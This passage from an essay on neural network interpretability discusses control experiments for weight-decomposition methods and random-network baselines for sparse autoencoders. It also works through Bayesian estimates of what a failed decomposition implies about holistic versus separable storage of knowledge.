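| Sparse, trained on stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on varied text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Superposed storage and the holistic thesis both predict the low figures for dense models, so those figures don't favour the holistic thesis. In the two-pair memory, for example, no weight would pass, because each one matters equally to both keys. The fall from 12.0 to 0.4 per cent is also a reason for caution, since most of the apparent successes in that model failed when tested on new text.

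### Which control networks researchers have tried

To interpret a failed decomposition, we also need to know how the method behaves on networks we already understand. Researchers have tested APD and SPD on toy networks with known mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues also cite a decomposition that found induction heads in a small transformer trained on a task that calls for them. (An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same thing will follow it again.)

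All of these are much simpler than a language model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) offers a larger test model, which has five layers and was trained on simple stories. The model's units deal mostly with syntax, the states of characters and narrative conventions, so it can't show whether a method would find mechanisms for abstract reasoning. Tracr, a tool mentioned by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, could provide another control by translating a program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers could then rotate the transformer's internal directions so that its mechanisms share weights.

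The method also needs controls without separable mechanisms, to check that it fails when it should. SPD passed a very simple test of this kind when it didn't split the extra matrix in the smallest toy networks. Untrained networks seem an obvious choice for a larger test, because they have no learned structure.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set. They made random versions of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for instance by replacing the weights in every matrix with noise of the same average and spread. In another version, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random code every time it appeared, which should destroy any pattern.

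They trained sparse autoencoders on every version and sampled 100 features from each. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used the explanation to judge whether the right words were marked in examples. In the largest model, the explanations worked about as well for the random versions as for the trained one, while the version with random token codes scored near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

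The features found in random networks may come from the text itself. Any particular word or topic is rare, and Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers preserve or even sharpen this pattern. One difference was that features from random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

A feature can therefore look interpretable in a network that has learned nothing. This strengthens the suspicion that the coherence of VPD's subcomponents comes partly from the text. The objection applies less to the removal experiments, because a random network has no knowledge of German or Python to lose.

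Bushnaq and colleagues' comparison with untrained subcomponents is a different check, because the language model is trained in both cases. Researchers running VPD on an untrained language model would need to choose the measure of error carefully, because a new model usually gives nearly the same probability to every token. If its scores for the tokens have a standard deviation of 0.5, its output differs from a uniform guess by a KL divergence of only about 0.125. VPD could then remove almost everything and the error would still be small. Using random weights as large as trained ones, as Heap and colleagues did, should make the test harder to pass by accident.

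Finding mechanisms in random weights would sometimes be correct. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) shows that transformers can learn algorithmic tasks when only the embeddings, the weights that convert tokens into activations and back, are trained and the other weights stay random. Those random weights must already contain structure that the embeddings can use.

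A third kind of control is a network trained entirely on random labels, which has to memorise each item because there is no rule to learn. It could still have separable mechanisms, since the two-pair memory also stores arbitrary pairs and can be decomposed perfectly. The control is therefore more useful as a comparison with a network trained on real labels. If VPD needed the same share of both networks for each input, a low active count would not be evidence of general mechanisms. Merullo and colleagues' image classifier comes close to this control, but they used curvature instead of VPD and made only a tenth of the labels random.

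### How much a failure should change our minds

Suppose the initial probability of holistic storage is 0.25. The method occasionally reports mechanisms that aren't there, so it fails on 98 per cent of holistic networks. It also misses many real mechanisms, so it fails on 70 per cent of separable networks. In a second case, researchers use controls to find and fix the method's faults until it fails on only 10 per cent of separable networks. The table shows what we would expect for 1,000 networks, 250 of them holistic.

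| Method | Failures on holistic networks | Failures on separable networks | Share of failures from holistic networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvements | 245 | 525 | 32% |
| After the improvements | 245 | 75 | 77% |

A failure of the unreliable method raises the probability that the network is holistic only from 0.25 to 0.32, while a failure of the better method raises it to 0.77. The unreliable method would succeed on 5 holistic networks and 225 separable ones, so a success would still be informative, lowering the probability to about 0.02.

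It takes many controls to show that the failure rate is as low as 10 per cent. If the true rate were 10 per cent, 29 controls in a row would still succeed almost 5 per cent of the time. The controls would also have to resemble the network in question, which toy networks would not.

Repeating a failed decomposition may add little evidence. Three independent failures of the unreliable method would raise the probability to 0.48. But if the criterion is wrong, every run will fail for the same reason, so the second and third failures add almost nothing. A method with a different criterion would help more. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes one called L3D, which looks for directions in the weights that explain how the output would change on each example, without reconstructing the weights themselves.

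Confirming a prediction of holistic storage could help as much as better controls. If 80 per cent of holistic networks and 10 per cent of separable ones showed even damage, finding it after the unreliable method had failed would raise the probability of holistic storage from 0.32 to 0.79. Finding uneven damage would lower it to 0.09. These figures assume that the two results are independent within each type of network, but they may not be. A researcher who divides the weights in the wrong places could get both a failed decomposition and even damage from a separable network.

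### Networks that come apart only in part

The calculation covers only two possibilities, but a network could also store some of what it has learned in separable mechanisms and the rest holistically. This mixed case is more plausible than a completely holistic network because separable parts have already been found in language models. The next table gives invented probabilities for the three possibilities and shows how they change if a method fails to decompose the whole network.

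| Separable mechanisms account for | Probability before | Chance of failure | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the network | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Part of it | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| All of it | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Given these figures, a failed decomposition mostly supports the mixed case. Researchers can build mixed networks deliberately. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's sparse story model, which comes from earlier work by Drori, has a sparse core and a dense output layer. This design loses less ability than making the whole network sparse.

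In an ordinary network, it is hard to tell whether the remainder is integrated or just unexplored. Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted method puts everything the target doesn't need into the remainder, including mechanisms that another run could separate. They also note that networks sometimes have several mechanisms for the same task. A decomposition might reproduce the output with one of them and leave the others in the remainder, where they would seem inseparable from the rest. Researchers should therefore test the remainder by decomposing it on other inputs and by checking whether removing different portions damages different abilities.

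A network might have an integrated core surrounded by separable items. In Merullo and colleagues' language model, memorised passages and rare facts depended on specialised directions, while reasoning depended more on directions that many inputs share. Removing the specialised directions reduced accuracy on the rarest kinds of fact, such as who runs a company, by as much as 78 per cent, but barely changed accuracy on common ones, such as a country's largest city. However, the shared directions could also contain several distinct mechanisms that are always on, in which case the core would not be integrated.

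### Explaining a system that does not come apart

Researchers could still explain an integrated network. For Bechtel and Richardson, dividing a system into parts with their own functions is a strategy for finding mechanistic explanations, and such an explanation is still possible when the strategy fails. The explanation has to show how the connected components produce the behaviour, and in an integrated system most of it describes the connections.

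For example, three units can be connected in a ring, where each outputs 1 when it receives 0 and 0 when it receives 1. If the first unit outputs 1, the second outputs 0 and the third outputs 1, which switches the first to 0. This change travels round the ring and switches the first unit back, and the cycle continues indefinitely. No single unit produces the rhythm, and removing any of them stops it. Two such units in a ring settle with one at 1 and the other at 0, and can store a binary digit. A signal returns inverted after an odd number of reversals and unchanged after an even number, which explains both behaviours without assigning either to a part.

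Merullo and colleagues' results include a modest explanation of this kind for a trained network. They measured how strongly different tasks used the flatter directions in the edited layers, and this roughly predicted which tasks the edit would damage most. They did not need to know what any single direction does. An explanation like this could help researchers predict and control a network even if no one could split it into mechanisms.

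The memory made from a seed is harder to explain. We know every step by which the generator turns the seed into answers, but if someone asks why the seventh answer is yes, we can only run the generator and check its output.
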